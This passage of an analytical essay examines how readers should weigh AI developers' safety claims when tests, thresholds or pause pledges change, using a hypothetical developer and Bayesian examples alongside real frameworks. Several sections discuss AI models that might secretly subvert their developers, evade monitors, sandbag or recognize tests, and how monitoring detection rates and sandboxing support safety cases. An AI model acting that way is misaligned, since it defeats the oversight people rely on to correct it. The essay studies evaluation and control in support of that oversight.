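A reader who sees only the new pass can't tell whether she should be 62% confident or 8%. She has to guess the chance that Alder switched because the model had failed. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that Alder changes its test only after a failure, and an 80% chance that it changed the test for an unrelated reason, her confidence should be 57%. If she thinks the two explanations are equally likely, it should be 47%, so the published pass makes her slightly less confident than she was before reading it.

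Alder can avoid this by naming the new test, and the date it will replace the old one, before running it on the model. An honest developer benefits from doing so, because suspicious readers will otherwise discount its results.

Publishing both results is better still, because readers then don't have to guess at Alder's motives. If the model passes both tests, confidence rises to 94% when the tests' errors are independent, but stays at about 90% when every dangerous model that passes the old test also passes the new one. As with choosing among several tests, the harm comes from withholding a result from the reader.

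Sometimes the old result was wrong. Suppose Alder shows that faulty grading made half of all safe models fail the old test. The failure is then much weaker evidence that the model is unsafe. Given both the old failure and the new pass, the probability that the model is safe becomes 48% instead of 8%, which is still too low to call it safe. An explanation that can change the estimate this much needs good support, such as the problem-by-problem audit OpenAI published for SWE-bench Verified.

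Outside assessors may be able to report failures that a developer would rather leave out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms that Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers at least know that something is missing.

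### Does the new test address the same risk?

A likelihood ratio applies to one danger at a time. A test of chemistry knowledge may have a ratio of 10 for poisons but 1 for hacking, so a pass gives no information about hacking.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed which dangers its framework covers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks that the company tracks most closely. They should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI put some risks that did not yet meet the criteria, such as sandbagging and autonomous replication, into a second group for which it was still developing tests. The revision also dropped persuasion.

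OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These measures may well prevent more harm than a pre-release test did, because a propaganda campaign takes time and leaves traces that investigators can find. But they don't show how persuasive a new model is. When OpenAI says that a model is below "High" in every tracked category, that is almost no evidence about its persuasiveness (the likelihood ratio is about 1), but a reader who remembers the GPT-4o card could easily assume that the statement covers persuasion.

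A test can also become less relevant to a risk while staying in the same category. In its November 2026 post on evaluations, Anthropic makes this point about refusal rates, which don't measure how much harm an answer would do.

### Did the threshold move with the test?

Changing only the threshold can weaken a safety claim as much as changing the test. Suppose safe models solve 30% of Alder's practice networks on average and dangerous ones solve 65%, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points. With the threshold at 50%, about 95% of safe models and 11% of dangerous ones score below it, so a reader who started at even odds can be 90% confident that a model below the threshold is safe. With the threshold at 70%, nearly all safe models and 66% of dangerous ones score below it, and the reader's confidence drops to 60%.

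If Alder publishes the score, readers can ignore the threshold. Its next model solved 55%, well below the new threshold. On the same assumptions, a dangerous model is about six times as likely as a safe one to score exactly 55%, so a reader who started at even odds should be only 14% confident that this model is safe.

Alder may still have been right to raise the threshold. If it had learned that dangerous models average 85% on these exercises, a threshold of 70% would give readers the 90% confidence they thought the old one gave them. So the important question is what evidence Alder has about the scores of dangerous models. The statement "We have updated our threshold to reflect what we have learned" doesn't provide any, but results from a few models deliberately trained to be dangerous might.

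When the test changes too, leaving the threshold alone can be the mistake, and Alder needs anchor models to find the equivalent limit.

### What follows from a failure?

If Alder never releases a model that fails its strong test, people can infer from the release that the model passed, and they can be 90% confident without seeing the score. If Alder releases its models whatever the result, people learn nothing from the release and stay at 50%, even though the test is the same.

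Policies between these extremes provide less assurance than they seem to. Suppose Alder releases a model that fails the test whenever a competitor is close behind, which is half the time. A safe model then has a 97.5% chance of reaching the public and a dangerous one has a 55% chance, so people can be only 64% confident that a released model is safe.

Some tests have consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it required its strictest security safeguards for work involving Astra or cyber models, and that a significant number of workloads would stay paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to use by employees and then to use by the public. OpenAI also gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.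 xAI, by contrast, called Grok 4.5's honesty score a "release indicator", so readers can't infer from the release that the score was good enough.

But when failing a test has consequences, the developer also has more reason to look for an easier one. A developer that promises to hold back failing models should therefore be especially careful to commit to the test in advance and publish every result.

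### Safety cases

Most safety claims rest on several tests, along with safeguards and judgments about how people will use the model. A safety case sets out how these fit together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already use safety cases in other industries where failures can kill people.

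A safety case has a main claim at the top, then the smaller claims that would together make it true, then the evidence for each. Alder's main claim might be that its model won't help amateurs break into company networks. Alder could support this by arguing that the model can't give that help, and support that argument with the score on the practice networks and evidence that the testers tried hard to get a high score.

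Anthropic's sketches of possible safety cases for its models use a definition from the UK's AI Safety Institute that limits the safety claim to a given application and environment. A case for a chatbot therefore doesn't automatically cover the same model working as an agent. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, but that a case should be clear enough to check and should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

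How much a safety claim weakens when a test is withdrawn depends on which argument the test supported. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes three arguments a developer could use: the system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would prevent one, or the system won't use its capabilities to cause one. Losing a capability test removes the evidence for the first argument but does little harm to the second.

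*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a comparison of eight release documents, includes an example of the argument from safeguards. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that several layers of safeguards reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A new capability test that confirmed the high risk would not affect Meta's claim, but evidence that people could get round the safeguards would undermine it.

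Samadi points out that developers rarely call their system cards safety cases, although readers have to use them that way. He finds the documents stronger where an outsider can trace the steps from capability to threshold, safeguards, remaining risk and decision. Being able to trace those steps also makes it easier to assess a change of test. If Alder's card lists 12 tests and concludes that the risk is low, nobody outside the company can tell how much the conclusion depended on the fourth test.

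OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

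The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists some of the guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should track whether models recognize tests, with thresholds that block further progress, have models attack the closed environments that contain them, keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and run live monitoring that can automatically pause training. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer that followed all of them would still need a separate argument for releasing the model. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process.

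### When one piece of evidence drops out

The pilot assessment by Apollo Research shows how claims in a safety case can depend on each other. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls,
- strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion,
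- models have not attempted subversion during internal use,
- the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Suppose a subversive model would certainly attempt subversion during internal use, and OpenAI's monitors would have a 90% chance of catching it. If they catch nothing, a reader who started at even odds can be 91% confident that the model isn't subversive, ignoring false alarms. If new research then cut the estimated detection rate to 30%, the records of internal use wouldn't change, but a subversive model would now leave a clean record 70% of the time, and the reader's confidence would fall to 59%. OpenAI would have withdrawn most of the support for the claim about internal use by withdrawing the evidence for detectability.

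When Alder retires a test, it therefore needs to check more than the line in the safety case that cites the test. It may also have used the test to set thresholds elsewhere or to check that its monitors work. It may have released a later model on the argument that the model was no more capable than one that had passed. The older results can stand if Alder retired the test only because newer models had saturated it, but if the test was faulty, Alder also needs to recheck the claims about models already on the market.

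Alder then has to find other evidence, make a narrower claim, or stop the activity the claim was meant to justify. For example, it might still be able to show that the model is safe for a few hundred vetted customers when it can no longer show that the model is safe for everyone.

OpenAI had to rethink a safety argument after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) alone. It restructured its research systems to cut them off from the internet and extended its monitoring to all internal uses of frontier models with tools. OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring most heavily during training, because it is less certain then that a model will behave. A newly discovered weakness in the sandbox therefore weakens the case for continuing to train a model more than the case for releasing a finished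 one, which depends more on the model's behavior and on other controls.

A well-organized safety case can still be wrong. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it was unsure how much structure was appropriate, and that most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments. Organizing the argument cannot show whether practice networks resemble real ones. But if Alder states that its claim depends on this resemblance, its critics know which experiment to ask for.

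### The charge of moved goalposts

In July 2026, the Summer edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded nine companies on 37 indicators. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers, a panel of seven academics and campaigners, called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

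The panel's complaint is about pledges to pause when a model fails a test, not about replacing tests, so it doesn't show that any test became easier. The panel is right that a company's releases become less reassuring if it used to hold back every failing model and now holds back only some of them, even if it runs exactly the same tests.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is too strong for at least some of them. Anthropic dropped its promise to always wait, but that doesn't mean it plans not to wait. The panel's evidence also ended on June 3, before OpenAI paused its Astra workloads and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions show that a company without a firm pledge may still stop. But outsiders can't predict when it will stop next time, and the main value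 of the pledge was that they could.

The grades are weaker evidence than the findings. Each is an average of opinions, reviewers chose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that people can download and modify, so it can't use some of the controls available to a company that keeps its models on its own servers. But the lack of those controls is also a reason to worry about what the models can do. Anthropic's B− for its safety framework was the highest on the scorecard, so the reviewers evidently did not think losing the pause pledge made the rest of the policy worthless.

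The index recommends that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds quantitative or measurable. This would make changes much easier to spot, as with xAI's limit on MASK, but a measurable threshold is only slightly better than a vague one if a breach leads to no action. xAI still had that limit when the panel collected its evidence, yet the index called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about deployment.

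### The case against frozen tests

Developers reply that fixed rules would soon be out of date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects developers to update their approaches as capabilities advance and as they learn which safeguards work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a similar point, but the reasons it gives for future updates are changes in the company's processes and in regulation, not scientific progress.

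The best evidence for the developers' argument comes from a model that OpenAI trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

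A developer would mislead people if it kept only its old tests after learning that they miss more dangerous models than it had thought. Suppose it believed that 10% of dangerous models could pass its test, and then learned that 40% could. A pass would now justify 70% confidence instead of 90%, even though neither the test nor the threshold had changed.

This is a convincing argument for adding tests but a much weaker one for dropping them, because Alder can usually keep running the old test next to the new one at little cost. OpenAI used the same failures to build its new tests and to improve the model, so passing them mainly shows that OpenAI fixed the problems it already knew about. Tests that OpenAI wrote without reference to those failures would be better evidence about problems nobody has seen yet.

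The argument also doesn't justify weaker pledges to pause. Learning that a test misses dangerous models is a reason to trust a pass less and, if anything, to be stricter about failures. Anthropic's main reason for ending its unconditional pledge was competition, which may be a good reason but is unrelated to how well anyone can measure risk. Alder could promise to hold back any model that fails its current test, and to name each replacement test before running it on a new model. It could then improve the test as often as it liked without weakening the promise.
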